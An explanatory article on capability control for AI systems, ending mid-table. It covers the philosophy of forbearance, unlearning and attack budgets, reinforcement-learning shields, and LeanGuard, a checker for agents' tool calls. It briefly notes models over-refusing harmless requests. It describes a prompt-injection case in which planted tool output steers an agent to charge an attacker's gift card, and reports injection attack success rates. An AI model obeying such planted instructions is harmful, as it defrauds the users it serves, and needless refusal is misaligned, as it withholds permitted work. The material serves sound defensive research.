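# How AI systems are built to refrain from actions they could take

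## What it means for a machine to refrain

An AI system refrains from an action when it could take the action but does not. Developers want this from a chatbot asked for a weapon recipe, a software agent with the password to a company's database, and a robot still learning to move among people. To get it, they can put a barrier between the system and the world, train the system to decline, or try to build it without the ability. Strictly speaking, a system without the ability does not refrain from anything, but users often cannot tell the difference.

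Suppose a user asks three chat assistants how to make a virus more lethal. The first model writes a full and correct reply, but a separate filter deletes it before it reaches the screen. The second model could have written the same reply, but it declines because its developer trained it to decline such questions. The third model was never trained on the relevant virology and can't answer. If all three assistants show the same polite apology, their behaviour looks identical to the user.

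The three assistants differ in latent capability, which is an ability that a system has but does not show in its ordinary behaviour. The filtered assistant has it in full, and anyone who switches off the filter gets the answer at once. The declining assistant has it too, but how much clever prompting or retraining it would take to bring it out is an open question. The ignorant assistant lacks it, at least until someone gives it a textbook. A record of harmless behaviour is therefore only weak evidence of what a system will do once its surroundings change.

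### Forbearing, preventing and disabling

To develop a logic of norms, the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright needed to distinguish forbearing from merely not acting. In *Act and Ability*, a chapter of his book *Norm and Action* (1963), he defines an agent as forbearing to do something on a given occasion if it "can do this thing but does in fact not do it". People don't forbear to change the weather, for example, because they can't change it.

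Von Wright calls this the weakest of a series of notions. In a stronger sense, the agent must also know that it can do the thing. In a still stronger sense, it must choose not to, and in the strongest, for which he reserves words like "abstain", it must feel some temptation. The weak sense is convenient for machines because it applies whether or not a language model knows or wants anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Deontic Logic* sets a rival account beside von Wright's, in which to refrain is to bring it about that one does not do the thing. That would rule out a model that merely happens to be writing about something else, but unlike the weak sense, it requires a view on what a model itself brings about.

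Von Wright's scheme also covers the other two assistants. To prevent someone from doing a thing is to make it impossible for them on that occasion, and one can only prevent what the other is able to do. Prevention leaves the general ability intact, while an injury that takes the ability away is what he calls disabling. A filter therefore prevents the model from acting, while a developer who removes a model's knowledge of virology disables it. (Von Wright adds that to hinder someone is to force him to forbear, so on his usage the filtered model forbears too, under compulsion.) He also separates ability from capacity, which he calls a "second order" ability. A thing is within someone's capacity if he could acquire the ability to do it. The ignorant assistant lacks the ability but may well have the capacity, since someone could train it.

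### What "can" means

All of this leans on the word "can". The most prominent account of it, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) finds suggested in Hume, is the conditional analysis: S has the ability to A if and only if S would A if S tried to A. On this test the ignorant assistant is unable to give the dangerous answer, since it can attempt one all day without success. The declining assistant is able. Nothing goes wrong with its attempts; it makes none. ("Trying" has to be a thin notion here. A model tries to answer when its output is best understood as a go at the question and not as something else, such as a refusal.)

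The philosopher Keith Lehrer made the best-known objection in 1968. He imagines being offered a bowl of sweets that contains small red sugar balls, to which he has a pathological aversion. He would take one if he chose to, but his aversion prevents him from choosing to, so the conditional is true even though he is unable to take one.

This applies uncomfortably well to a model trained to refuse. Suppose the training were so thorough that no prompt could get the model to attempt an answer. Under the conditional analysis, it would still have the ability to answer, because a real attempt would succeed. A user who could only prompt the model could fairly reply that it is unable to answer.

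Defenders of the analysis have several replies. One is to separate psychological from non-psychological ability and apply the analysis only to the latter. Christopher Peacocke instead requires that the possibility of the agent trying be a "close" one, where a possibility is distant if we can reasonably rely on its not coming about. The encyclopedia's counterexample to Peacocke is an aversion that comes and goes like a mood. While it lasts, the agent is as unable to act as the one in Lehrer's example, but it could lift at any moment, so the possibility of trying is close enough to meet Peacocke's condition.

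This probably defeats Peacocke's proposal as an analysis of the ordinary word, but his condition is still useful to someone deploying a model. Whether they can rely on the model never to try something depends on who can interfere with it. If a rephrased request overcomes the model's aversion, nobody should rely on it. If the aversion withstands every prompt but not an afternoon of retraining, the same aversion may be dependable in a model behind a company's website and worthless in an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the parameters so that anyone can run and alter it.

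The simple conditional also has trouble with outside interference. A crystal glass stuffed with packaging is still fragile, although it would not break if struck. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's terms, the packaging "masks" the disposition, while a glass that would turn to steel just before the blow is a case of "finking". In an AI service, a filter is like the packaging, and passing dangerous requests to a weaker model is closer to the glass turning to steel. In either case, one has to say whether the claim is about the model or the whole service, because the service can be unable to deliver what the model is able to write.

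### How a language model comes by its abilities

A language model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, typically billions of them, called parameters or weights. Given some text, it computes how likely each possible next token (a word or word fragment) is, and it writes by picking one and repeating the process. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous collection of text through the model and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. The model gains abilities as a by-product, so one that learns to predict virology papers well also learns some virology.

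Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of data. The developer shows the model examples of good answers, then has people or other models rate its answers and adjusts the weights towards highly rated ones. Chat models learn to decline requests mostly at this stage. Finally, the developer wraps the model in software that supplies standing instructions, checks what goes in and out, and may offer tools. To use a tool, the model writes a request, such as a web search or a command, in an agreed format. An ordinary program carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next. A model that works through a task by repeating this loop is called an agent.

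### Suppression and removal

Developers can set limits at each of these stages, and *Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) sorts the available methods into three layers accordingly. Data-based control changes what the model learns from, for example by leaving out hazardous texts. Learning-based control changes the model's weights or the internal activity they produce. It includes refusal training and unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge of a chosen subject from a trained model. System-based control surrounds the deployed model with filters, monitors and rules about which tools it may use.

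The distinction between suppression and removal applies across these layers. A suppressed capability is hard to reach but still in the model, while a removed one is absent, either because someone took it out or because it never formed. System-based controls can only suppress capabilities, since they do not change the model. Siddiqui and colleagues read the evidence as showing that training on demonstrations and ratings also mostly suppresses them. Data-based methods and unlearning might remove capabilities, but Siddiqui and colleagues cite several studies in which supposedly unlearned knowledge came back.

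Training can easily make a model refuse questions it can still answer. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) trained models to refuse geography questions, such as what the capital of Canada is. The models learned to refuse, but when they had to judge each city on a list with a yes or a no, they usually favoured the right one if it was there. The experimenters could therefore learn almost nothing from the refusals about what the models knew.

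Evidence from inside the model is weaker. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models were told not to mention a concept. Even when the output obeyed the instruction, simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity could still detect the concept well (a score of 0.86, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But the instruction has to name the concept, so some trace of it is to be expected, and finding a trace falls far short of showing that the model has the skill to use the concept.

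Some researchers think developers must remove parts of a model to rid it of hazardous knowledge. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) argues that refusal training and unlearning leave all the parameters in place, so the developer always delivers the hazardous knowledge with the model. It proposes gathering that knowledge into separable components and shipping the model without them. "Always" seems too strong, since changing parameters can destroy information just as deleting them can. The claim fits the results of unlearning so far better, since none of the methods that Proud and Fram tested both removed a capability selectively and kept it out under attack.

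None of the three layers is safe on its own. Filtering data works only if the developer finds nearly every relevant text, and fixing a mistake requires expensive retraining. Further training can reverse changes to the weights. Rules around a deployed system can give firm guarantees about, say, access to a bank account, but whoever holds the weights can run the model without them. All three layers are also vulnerable to a capable model working out a missing piece of hazardous knowledge from harmless facts that nobody thought to withhold. Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that developers should combine all three layers.

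### Hard limits and context

They argue more broadly that capability control should be a separate goal from alignment, the effort to make a model follow human intentions and values. They say alignment depends on context. An answer that suits a classroom can be unethical or illegal elsewhere, and people exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational. They therefore argue that capability control should consist of hard limits that apply in every context. For example, they say a system should give nobody detailed operational guidance on making human pathogens more lethal.

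The paper seems right that a developer who treats capability control as a by-product of alignment will tend to look for it only in training, and may neglect the data beforehand and the software around the model afterwards. The paper also conjectures that capability control causes most of the performance loss from alignment training, and points to models that refuse harmless requests. It has no measurement that separates the effects of capability control from those of alignment, so the conjecture should carry little weight.

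Siddiqui and colleagues argue that even a fully aligned model needs hard limits, rather than relying only on its judgement of each case, because a well-crafted context can mislead judgement that responds to context. A more awkward objection to hard limits is that most dangerous knowledge is also useful. The virology behind a vaccine overlaps with the virology behind a weapon, and a security engineer needs to know how attacks work. Siddiqui and colleagues concede this and list it among their open problems. Their pathogen example is persuasive largely because so few people have a legitimate reason to ask. In ordinary virology or network security, many more people do, and a limit that ignores context would block many legitimate requests.

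Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, suggest a compromise between fixed limits and limits that depend on context. They pretrain a single model with detachable modules, each specialising in one sensitive subject. A company could then give a vaccine laboratory the model with its virology module and give everyone else the model without it. The limit is fixed for any given user, whatever story they put in the prompt, but it still depends on context because the company decides who gets which version.

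This suggests that the weak point is context that the user supplies and nobody checks, rather than context in general. Anyone can claim to be a virologist in a chat window, but an institution's credentials, which the company examines before it switches on a module, are much harder to fake. So the case for separating capability control from alignment still holds, but limits should apply regardless of context only for a short list of things that no one should get. For everything else, it is more useful to establish the context outside the conversation.

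Siddiqui and colleagues call system-based control, which puts barriers outside the AI, a primary line of defence for future agents. Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* gives such barriers a smaller role. It distinguishes an AI that wants to do the right thing with an internet connection, an AI that does nothing with the connection because its programmers have not yet approved that domain, and an AI that people try to keep offline with air gaps and shielding. It recommends that designers rely on the first two approaches and add barriers only as a fallback, on the assumption that the AI will get internet access one day anyway. The two positions differ partly because the Arbital article concerns a very capable AI that would itself look for holes in the barrier, whereas Siddiqui and colleagues worry mainly about people who misuse a model and about models that fail. A barrier that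 stops a careless agent from emptying a bank account is worth having even if it would not stop a much cleverer one.

### Unable, within a budget

Lehrer's sweets, the open-weight model and the vaccine laboratory all show that saying a model "cannot" do something is incomplete without specifying which changes to the system are permitted and what resources are available for making them. A system can be defined as unable to do X, relative to a set of permitted changes and a resource limit, if no combination of those changes within that limit produces a system that does X. The permitted changes may include new prompts, extra tools, supplied information and further training. The limit applies to whatever is scarce, such as attempts, examples, computing time or money.

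An earlier version of this idea in philosophy is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the modal analysis, under which S has the ability to A if and only if S does A in some possible world that satisfies a condition C. The analysis does not specify C, which here is satisfied by the worlds that someone can reach with the permitted changes and the given budget. Anthony Kenny objected that a hopeless darts player may hit the bull once in a lifetime without having the ability to hit it. The same objection applies here, so doing X must mean doing it at some stated rate. How high to set the rate depends on the harm. One success in a thousand may be enough for an attacker who can test a piece of malicious code in a second, but it is not enough for someone whose failed experiments each take a month.

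Proud and Fram write down nearly the same thing for open-weight models. Leaving aside a term for numerical rounding, their condition is

max M_f(a(θ)) ≤ τ, over all attacks a in A(B) and all question formats f in F.

Here θ stands for the weights after the developer has edited them, A(B) is the set of attacks possible within budget B, M_f is the model's score when the questions come in format f, and τ is the highest score the developer will tolerate. A second condition limits the damage to everything the model should stay good at. The first condition uses the maximum score over all attacks and formats, so the model fails if one attack within the budget works, even if most don't. It also fails if it refuses direct questions but scores above τ on multiple-choice ones.

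With no limit on B, the condition fails for every model, because an attacker with enough computing power can train a new one from scratch. Proud and Fram conclude that a defender can only increase the computing power an attack needs. Some recent work states its results in terms of the attacker's budget. Roland and colleagues test their detached modules by fine-tuning on 512 passages from the missing subject, about half a million tokens, and say that a much larger budget would produce part of the capability even in a model never trained on the subject. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reports that, to reach an ordinary model's performance on medical text, an attacker needs over 20 times as many tokens of such text after the paper's pretraining method as after data filtering alone.

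Other distinctions depend on how much someone can spend on changing the model. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) separates latent capabilities, which prompting or steering (adjusting a model's internal activity while it runs) can bring out, from absent ones, which a model can acquire only through training. This distinction is sensible for someone who sells access to a model and keeps the weights, but wrong for an open-weight release, where training the model to acquire an "absent" capability may take only a few dollars.

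Whether a model can do something may depend on the information it is given. The ignorant assistant cannot answer the question about the virus if the user may only reword it, but it may become able to with a search engine, even with its weights unchanged. If the user instead pastes the complete answer into the prompt and asks for a copy, the model shows only that it can copy, so the definition must specify how much of the answer the supplied material may contain. Even with a precise definition, no tester can run every attack in A(B). Failed attempts are evidence of inability only to the extent that the attempts were good, so proving that a model cannot do something is much harder than proving that it can.

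## Blocking the unsafe actions of a learning agent

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called a reward. Over many attempts, it adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to collect as much reward as possible in the long run. Because the agent learns by trial and error, it has to make mistakes, which is acceptable in a video game but not on a factory floor. A negative reward for each accident doesn't solve this, because the agent receives it only after the accident.

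*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposes placing a "shield" between the agent and its environment. The shield blocks unsafe actions and allows all others. Checks on the tool calls of language-model agents also sit between the agent and its environment, but in reinforcement learning engineers can often calculate in advance exactly which actions to block.

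### Building a shield

The paper's running example is a 100-litre hot-water tank whose inflow valve is controlled by the agent. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and none while it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second in either case. The heater's energy use depends on how full the tank is, but nobody knows exactly how, so the agent has to learn which levels save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

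The engineers first write these rules in linear temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators for time. G means "at every step", and X means "at the next step". With steps of one second, the rules for the tank are:

G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)
∧ G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))
∧ G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

Under the second line, a valve that is open now and closed at the next step must stay closed for the two steps after that. The third line is the equivalent rule for opening. The method accepts only safety rules, meaning rules whose every breach shows up after a finite number of steps. "The tank never overflows" is a safety rule, but "The tank is eventually full" isn't, because however long the tank has been half empty, it might still fill up.

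Next, the engineers need a model of the environment. It can be very coarse. For the tank, it contains little more than the ranges of inflow and outflow, and leaves out the heater and all probabilities. But it must be conservative, meaning that anything the real tank can do is also possible in the model.

A program then combines the rules and the model into a game between the environment and the agent. Each turn, the environment makes any move the model permits, such as a rise in the water level, and the agent responds with an action. The agent wins if the game never reaches a state that breaks a rule. For the tank, the game has 602 states, which record the water level, the valve's position and how recently the valve switched.

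The winning region is the set of states from which the agent can keep to the rules forever, whatever the environment does. To find it, the program starts with all the states that break no rule. It then removes every state in which some move by the environment would leave the agent without an action that stays in the set. Removing a state can leave the agent without such an action in other states, so the program repeats this step until there are no more states to remove. The shield then allows exactly those actions that are certain to keep the agent inside the winning region.

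Suppose the tank contains 95 litres and the valve has been closed for some time. Opening the valve can't overflow the tank in the next second, since there is room for 5 litres and at most 2 will arrive. But the level could reach 97 litres after one second and 99 after two, and then the agent would have no safe action left. Keeping the valve open could raise the level to 101, and closing it would break the three-second rule. The program therefore strikes out this state. It also strikes out the state one second earlier, when the agent could only keep the valve open and risk reaching 99 litres. The shield therefore has to block the opening at 95 litres, two seconds before the agent could run out of safe actions.

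The shield allows the agent to open the valve only at 93 litres or below, because 93 + 3 × 2 = 99. It allows the agent to close the valve only at 4 litres or above, because 4 − 3 × 1 = 1, whereas a tank that started at 3 litres could run dry.

### Before the agent or after it

A preemptive shield comes before the agent and gives it a list of safe actions to pick from at every step. In the example, the only action on the list at 95 litres is to keep the valve closed. A post-posed shield comes after the agent and replaces any unsafe choice with a safe action. This works even for an agent whose policy no longer changes, and the agent needs no information about the shield. To give the agent more influence, Alshiekh and colleagues also let it submit several actions in order of preference, and the shield takes the first safe one.

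When the shield overrides an action, the designers have to decide how to reward the agent's original proposal. If the agent proposes to open the valve and the shield keeps it closed, the next reward results from keeping it closed. The designers can punish the proposal to open, so that the agent learns to avoid it without ever flooding the tank. Or they can give the proposal the reward that the replacement earned, but then the agent has no reason to stop making unsafe proposals, since they do no harm while the shield is there. Alshiekh and colleagues say that the shield has to stay on after training under both schemes, because even punishment doesn't guarantee that the final policy will make no unsafe proposals.

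### Minimum interference and convergence

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible. This matters because a shield could also keep a robot from hitting walls by never letting it move. Theirs blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and with everything that has happened so far, the action would create a risk of breaking the rules no matter what the agent did afterwards.

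This minimum depends on the model. If the engineers knew only that the inflow was at most 4 litres a second, the shield would have to block opening above 87 litres, even if the real pipe never delivered more than 2. With vaguer knowledge, the shield is still safe but leaves the agent fewer options.

Some learning algorithms are proven to converge on the best policy if they run long enough in an environment whose rules stay fixed. To preserve these proofs, Alshiekh and colleagues treat the shield and the environment together as one new environment, in which unsafe actions either don't exist or have the effects of safe ones. For this to work, the shield's way of choosing replacement actions must not change over time, and in general the agent must be able to observe the shield's internal state, such as how long ago the valve switched. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*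 (2025) proves a related result for filters that prevent every violation while restricting the agent as little as possible. An agent that trains with such a filter converges to the best of all the safe policies, so with enough training it performs as well as the safety rules allow.

### The experiments and the guarantee

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on four kinds of problem. In two grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured areas in a fixed order without hitting a wall. One world also had bombs that the robot could stay on for at most two steps, and the other had a moving opponent. Only the unshielded robots collected negative rewards. In the world with the opponent, the only robot to find the best path was a shielded one that submitted three ranked actions and was not punished for unsafe proposals.

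A simulated car with a shield never crashed while learning to drive around a block, and it learned faster than a car without one, which was still crashing at the end of training. In the Atari submarine game Seaquest, the shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, and the agent scored about the same as it did without the shield. In the water tank problem, all the agents found the best policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner. The faster learning is unsurprising, since the shield supplies knowledge that an unshielded agent has to acquire. The problems were also small, and the experimenters had an exact model of the grid worlds.

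The guarantee is more important than the learning speed. If the model is conservative, no agent behind the shield can break the rules, however badly it has learned, so an inspector can ignore the agent and check only the rules, the model and the program that builds the shield. This may still be hard. Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that people often find a shield's decisions as difficult to interpret as the agent's. Their paper uses decision trees to explain the shield's decisions.

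If the model is not conservative, the guarantee doesn't hold. With a real inflow of 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could take the tank to 102. The game also counts every state in which the environment has departed from the model as a win for the agent, so from then on the shield has no grounds for blocking anything. The protection can therefore disappear just when something unexpected happens, but some convention like this is unavoidable because no action is safe in an environment that might do anything.

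### When nobody has an exact model

Much of the later research tries to rely less on a good model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) builds shields for agents that see only part of their surroundings. This requires knowing which changes of state are possible, but not how probable each one is. If the only goal is to avoid bad states, the model may include changes that never happen in reality, but it must include all those that do. The researchers note that weaker models generally can't support the same hard guarantee.

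In large environments, there may be too many states to analyse in advance. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that instead calculates the risk of each available action while the agent is running, over a limited number of future steps, and blocks actions whose risk is too high. In a test on a two-player version of the game Snake, looking up to 17 steps ahead took less than a second. Using the full winning region prevents the agent from reaching a position where every action is dangerous, but this method can miss such a position if the danger lies just beyond the steps it checks.

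When safety-relevant probabilities are unknown, engineers can estimate them from data. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by le Court et al. (2025), gives strict guarantees when these probabilities are known. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) drop that condition in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They use samples to calculate a range for each probability that contains the true value with high confidence, and they assume the worst value in every range. The agent starts with a budget for the total probability of breaking the rule, say 1%. The shield allows only choices for which the expected remaining budget, under these worst-case values, is no larger than the current one.

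The shield guarantees, with a stated confidence, that the probability of a violation stays under a stated limit. More data narrows the ranges and lets the shield block fewer actions. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also show that shields built on single best estimates, without ranges, can break the safety rule. Their method needs data from earlier runs or a simulator to build the shield, so the problem of safe exploration falls to whoever collects that data.

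Guarantees get weaker still when the environment changes. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) describes a shield that infers hidden properties of the environment while it runs. The shield consistently reduced violations in simulation, but the theory bounds only their average rate. Such a bound may be good enough for limiting wear on a valve, but it would be a poor basis for letting a robot work next to people.

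### What the agent learns behind a shield

If the shield prevents every accident, the agent has no accidents to learn from. Researchers can switch the shield off after training to test whether the agent has learned any caution.

Könighofer and colleagues tested Snake agents with and without a shield. The agents' rewards encouraged them to cut off their opponent, a tactic that brings them close to a collision. With the shield off, an agent trained without one won 870 of 1,000 games, and an agent trained behind a strict shield won 698. With the shield on, they won 913 and 906. The agent trained behind the shield had learned to play well, but it relied on the shield for much of its collision avoidance, so in von Wright's terms the shield had prevented it from crashing and it had not learned to forbear.

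*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger drop. Its simulated robot chooses velocities rather than moves on a board, so the filter uses a control barrier function. This function, h, is positive while the robot is at a safe distance from obstacles and zero at the edge of the safe area. The filter requires h to fall no faster than a constant α times its current value, so the robot has to approach obstacles more slowly as it gets closer. If a proposed velocity breaks this limit, the filter changes it just enough to meet the limit. Robots trained with the filter alone reached their goal in 98.8% of test environments with the filter on and 38.7% with it off. Robots trained and tested without a filter reached it in 51.4%.

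One reason is that the filter turns many different unsafe proposals into the same safe action, so they all earn the same reward. Driving straight at a wall then looks as good to the agent as slightly misjudging a corner. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant et al., 2025) calls this action aliasing. Another reason is that the filter keeps the agent away from near-collisions, so the agent has no relevant experience when it gets into one without the filter.

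One remedy is to penalize the agent whenever the shield blocks an action. In Snake, a fixed penalty helped only a little, raising the number of unshielded wins from 698 to 776 after training with the strict shield. A penalty helped much more in Yang and colleagues' experiment, where success without the filter rose from 38.7% to 92.7%. Their penalty grew with the distance between the proposed velocity and the safe one, which probably explains part of the difference, because it restores information that aliasing destroys. However, robots trained with the penalty and no filter reached 91.9%. This suggests that the robots trained with both learned nearly all of their caution from the penalty, although the filter did prevent accidents during training.

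Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, tried a more direct approach on teams of robots that have to cross each other's paths. When three robots were trained with a standard learning algorithm and a filter, they crashed in 98.3% of episodes among four obstacles once the filter was turned off. Training the policy only on the actions the robots actually carried out, after the filter's corrections, reduced the figure to 8.0%. The researchers also generated artificial near-collisions, ran the filter on each, and trained the policy to imitate its output. With both changes, robots that sensed only their immediate surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 episodes across several settings.

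They also prove a safety bound for the policy without its filter, for robots that control their velocity directly. If the policy never makes h fall more than ν faster than the filter would allow, then h never drops below −ν/α, however long the robots run. Small errors therefore don't accumulate, and the filter's safety margin can absorb them. But the guarantee depends on ν staying small in the situations the robots actually meet, which training makes likely but can't ensure. When the researchers put sixteen robots in a space where the policy had trained with three, collisions occurred in 7% of episodes.

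Two other experiments suggest that training behind a barrier can leave an agent safer or more capable than training without one, even after the barrier is gone. Carr and colleagues trained agents on six difficult navigation and search tasks with rare rewards. Averaged over the tasks, agents that had never had a shield broke the safety rule 1,023 times in 5,000 episodes after training. Agents that lost their shield suddenly partway through training broke it 502 times. Agents whose shield the experimenters phased out, by applying it with a steadily shrinking probability, broke it only 5 times. The agents kept learning after the change, so these results don't show what they had learned from the shield alone. The gradual method let agents experience a few consequences of their own mistakes, with 27 violations during training compared with 1,867 for the sudden switch-off.

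Huang and Ontañón (2020) found both patterns in one strategy game, as they report in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*. Invalid moves in this game are useless rather than dangerous. The researchers hid many of them from an agent during training and then stopped hiding them. On the smallest map, the agent's score fell from 40 to about 34, while the best agent trained with penalties for invalid moves still scored 40. On the largest map, the first agent's score fell to about 17 and it made about 150 invalid choices per game, but no agent trained with penalties scored more than 0.5.

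These experiments suggest that the result depends on how hard the task is to learn without a shield. If an unshielded agent can learn the task, it also learns about the dangers along the way, and an agent that was shielded from them does worse by comparison. If an unshielded agent learns almost nothing, the shielded agent does better even without its shield, because it knows how to do the task. Neither case supports switching off a shield on the assumption that the agent has learned the shield's rules.

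Some designers see no need for the agent itself to learn the filter's limits. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) accepts that an agent may become dependent on its filter, and considers this harmless if the filter stays on. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) keeps the same filter in training and in use so that the policy learns to achieve its goals without triggering needless corrections. This seems right wherever running the filter is practical, which it isn't always. For twenty robots, Gadipudi and colleagues' central filter took 16.9 milliseconds per step, a third of the time available, and required the position of every robot.

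A shield that stays on is also a single point of failure, since someone could disable it or feed it false sensor readings. Operators who can't rule this out should combine the shield with penalties or distillation during training, and test the agent in a simulator with the shield off.

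## Checking every tool call of a language-model agent

Engineers can put a checker between a language-model agent and its tools to compare each proposed call with a written policy before the tool runs. An airline's customer-service desk, for example, has a list of the tools its agent can call, a database of bookings and a written policy. Nobody has a model of everything that might happen next at the desk, like the model of the water tank that the shield on its valve used.

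Tools often don't check whether a call is allowed. τ²-bench is a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. Some of its tools carry out any correctly formatted call, even one the policy forbids, because the policy exists only as text in the agent's instructions. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that 78% of observed failures on airline tasks were silent, meaning the database ended up wrong but no tool raised an error.

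*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker written in Lean 4, a programming language in which people can also prove theorems about their programs. The checker is a good case study because the proofs show exactly what such a checker can guarantee.

### One exchange, from proposal to admission

Suppose a customer of an online shop wants to exchange an item for a more expensive one. A tool the agent uses returns text in which an attacker has planted a note. The note claims that the customer has already approved the exchange and tells the agent to charge the price difference to the attacker's gift card. Planting instructions like this is called prompt injection. An unguarded agent follows the note and makes the exchange without asking the customer.

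With LeanGuard, the call goes to the checker before it reaches the tool. LeanGuard takes a snapshot of the shop's database and uses it, along with a journal of earlier events, to collect the facts that the rules need. The order belongs to this customer, so the ownership rule holds. But the journal contains no confirmation of this exchange, and the gift card isn't on the customer's account. The note makes no difference, because text in a tool's output never counts as evidence. LeanGuard denies the call and sends the agent the names of the failed rules and a hint to ask the customer to confirm the exchange.

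The agent asks the customer to confirm, and the customer does so on a trusted screen. The agent then proposes the exchange again, this time with a payment method that must come from the account. LeanGuard repeats the whole check and admits the call. It records the call in the journal before the tool runs, so the agent can't make the exchange twice if the connection drops before an answer comes back. The confirmation can be used only once, and only for this exchange with these details.

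### The admission rule

A LeanGuard policy contains three kinds of rules. A permit places an action in an authorized class, a requirement adds a condition that the call must meet, and a prohibition blocks a call outright. If c stands for the proposed call together with the relevant facts and the history, the decision is

allow ⇔ (some permit p has p(c)) ∧ (every requirement r has r(c)) ∧ (no prohibition f has f(c)) ∧ ErrorFree(c),

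counting only the rules that apply to the call. In other words, LeanGuard admits a call if some permit holds, every requirement holds, no prohibition applies and nothing failed to evaluate.

Under default denial, every call needs a permit, so the agent can't use a tool that nobody has written a permit for. A broad permit can't override an unmet requirement, so engineers can add a safeguard without rewriting the permits.

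The condition about errors keeps missing data from helping to authorize a call. Suppose a rule prohibits canceling orders that have shipped, and the database has lost the status of one order. If the checker treated "this order has shipped" as false, the prohibition wouldn't apply, and the checker might allow the cancellation even if the order had shipped. LeanGuard distinguishes a false statement from one it can't evaluate, and denies the call in the second case.

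Rules can also refer to the past. For example, a rule can allow the agent to change an order only if it has read that same order at some earlier point. Unlike the water-tank shield, LeanGuard doesn't look ahead, so it admits any call that satisfies the rules now, even if the call leaves the agent with no permitted way to finish the task.

### What the theorem guarantees

Sankar and colleagues prove that, for any policy and context, LeanGuard returns "allow" only when the context satisfies the admission rule. A separate mathematical definition of the policy language specifies what the rule means, so the proof rules out programming errors in the part of LeanGuard that evaluates rules. Lean checks the proofs once, when engineers build the policy, and individual calls need no new proof.

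Applying this theorem to the shop assumes that the facts given to the checker are true and that every consequential call passes through the checker. If both assumptions hold, the agent can't make a change that the policy denies, however badly someone has misled it.

Either assumption can fail while the theorem remains true. In the experiments, a language model stood in for the trusted confirmation screen and sometimes produced faulty confirmations, including one that omitted a customer's payment limit. LeanGuard then applied its rules correctly to false information. The assumption that every call passes through the checker fails if the agent can reach the outside world another way, as in several cybersecurity tests in 2026 that ran without the intended barrier.

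The guarantee covers only what the system executes, not what the model intends or could do. The agent in the example was able to charge the attacker's card, and probably would have done so without the checker. LeanGuard also doesn't necessarily change what the agent attempts. When denials came without an explanation, one small model made 271 blocked calls while attempting 141 distinct actions.

### Results in customer service

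Sankar and colleagues tested five models from the Qwen family, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 tasks from τ²-bench. The policies for these tasks had 45 rules for 43 tools. Without a guard, the agents executed at least 33 forbidden calls that changed the database, in 28 of 1,390 conversations. The true number may be higher, because the researchers found these calls by replaying the records, and they couldn't tell from a replay whether a customer had consented. With LeanGuard, the agents executed no forbidden calls.

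The absence of violations follows from the design, since the same policy defines the violations and blocks them. The effect on task success is more informative. Task success was 72.7% without a guard and 70.9% with LeanGuard and its explanations, a difference that could be due to chance. When LeanGuard denied actions without explaining why, task success was 68.9%, a drop that is harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.007). Explanations helped agents meet the missing requirement and then complete the action, which they did 48 times with explanations and 34 times without.

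The average combines a loss of 7.9 percentage points in the shop with gains of about 2.5 points in each of the other two businesses. One of the shop's rules was stricter than the benchmark's policy and stopped 158 calls, which may explain part of the loss.

The researchers also had a language model judge the conversations against the full written policy. It flagged 9.7% of the unguarded conversations and 6.5% of those with LeanGuard and explanations. Some of the remaining flags were the judge's mistakes, but others concerned requirements that nobody had turned into rules, such as not transferring customers to a human too early. These figures are rough because the judge was one of the tested models. Still, the reduction of about a third probably reflects compliance with the written policy better than the fall from 33 violations to none.

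Some shields replace an unsafe action with a safe one. LeanGuard can search for a small change to a denied call that would make it allowed. On recorded conversations, it found one for 88 of the 252 denials caused by wrong details in a call, usually within a few milliseconds. Most of these changes would have sent a refund to the original payment method. The agents never received the suggestions, so the suggestions' effect on task success is unknown.

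### The cost of default denial

The second benchmark, DTap, tests agents against prompt injection. Direct attacks put the malicious instruction in the request itself, and indirect attacks hide it in material the agent reads. LeanGuard let the agents read the customer's own records and public data, but the researchers issued no permissions to change anything. With LeanGuard, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9% and that of indirect attacks from 22.3% to 3.8%, but success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The table shows the percentages without and with LeanGuard in five of the seven areas.

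| Area | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful direct attacks |
|---|---|---|
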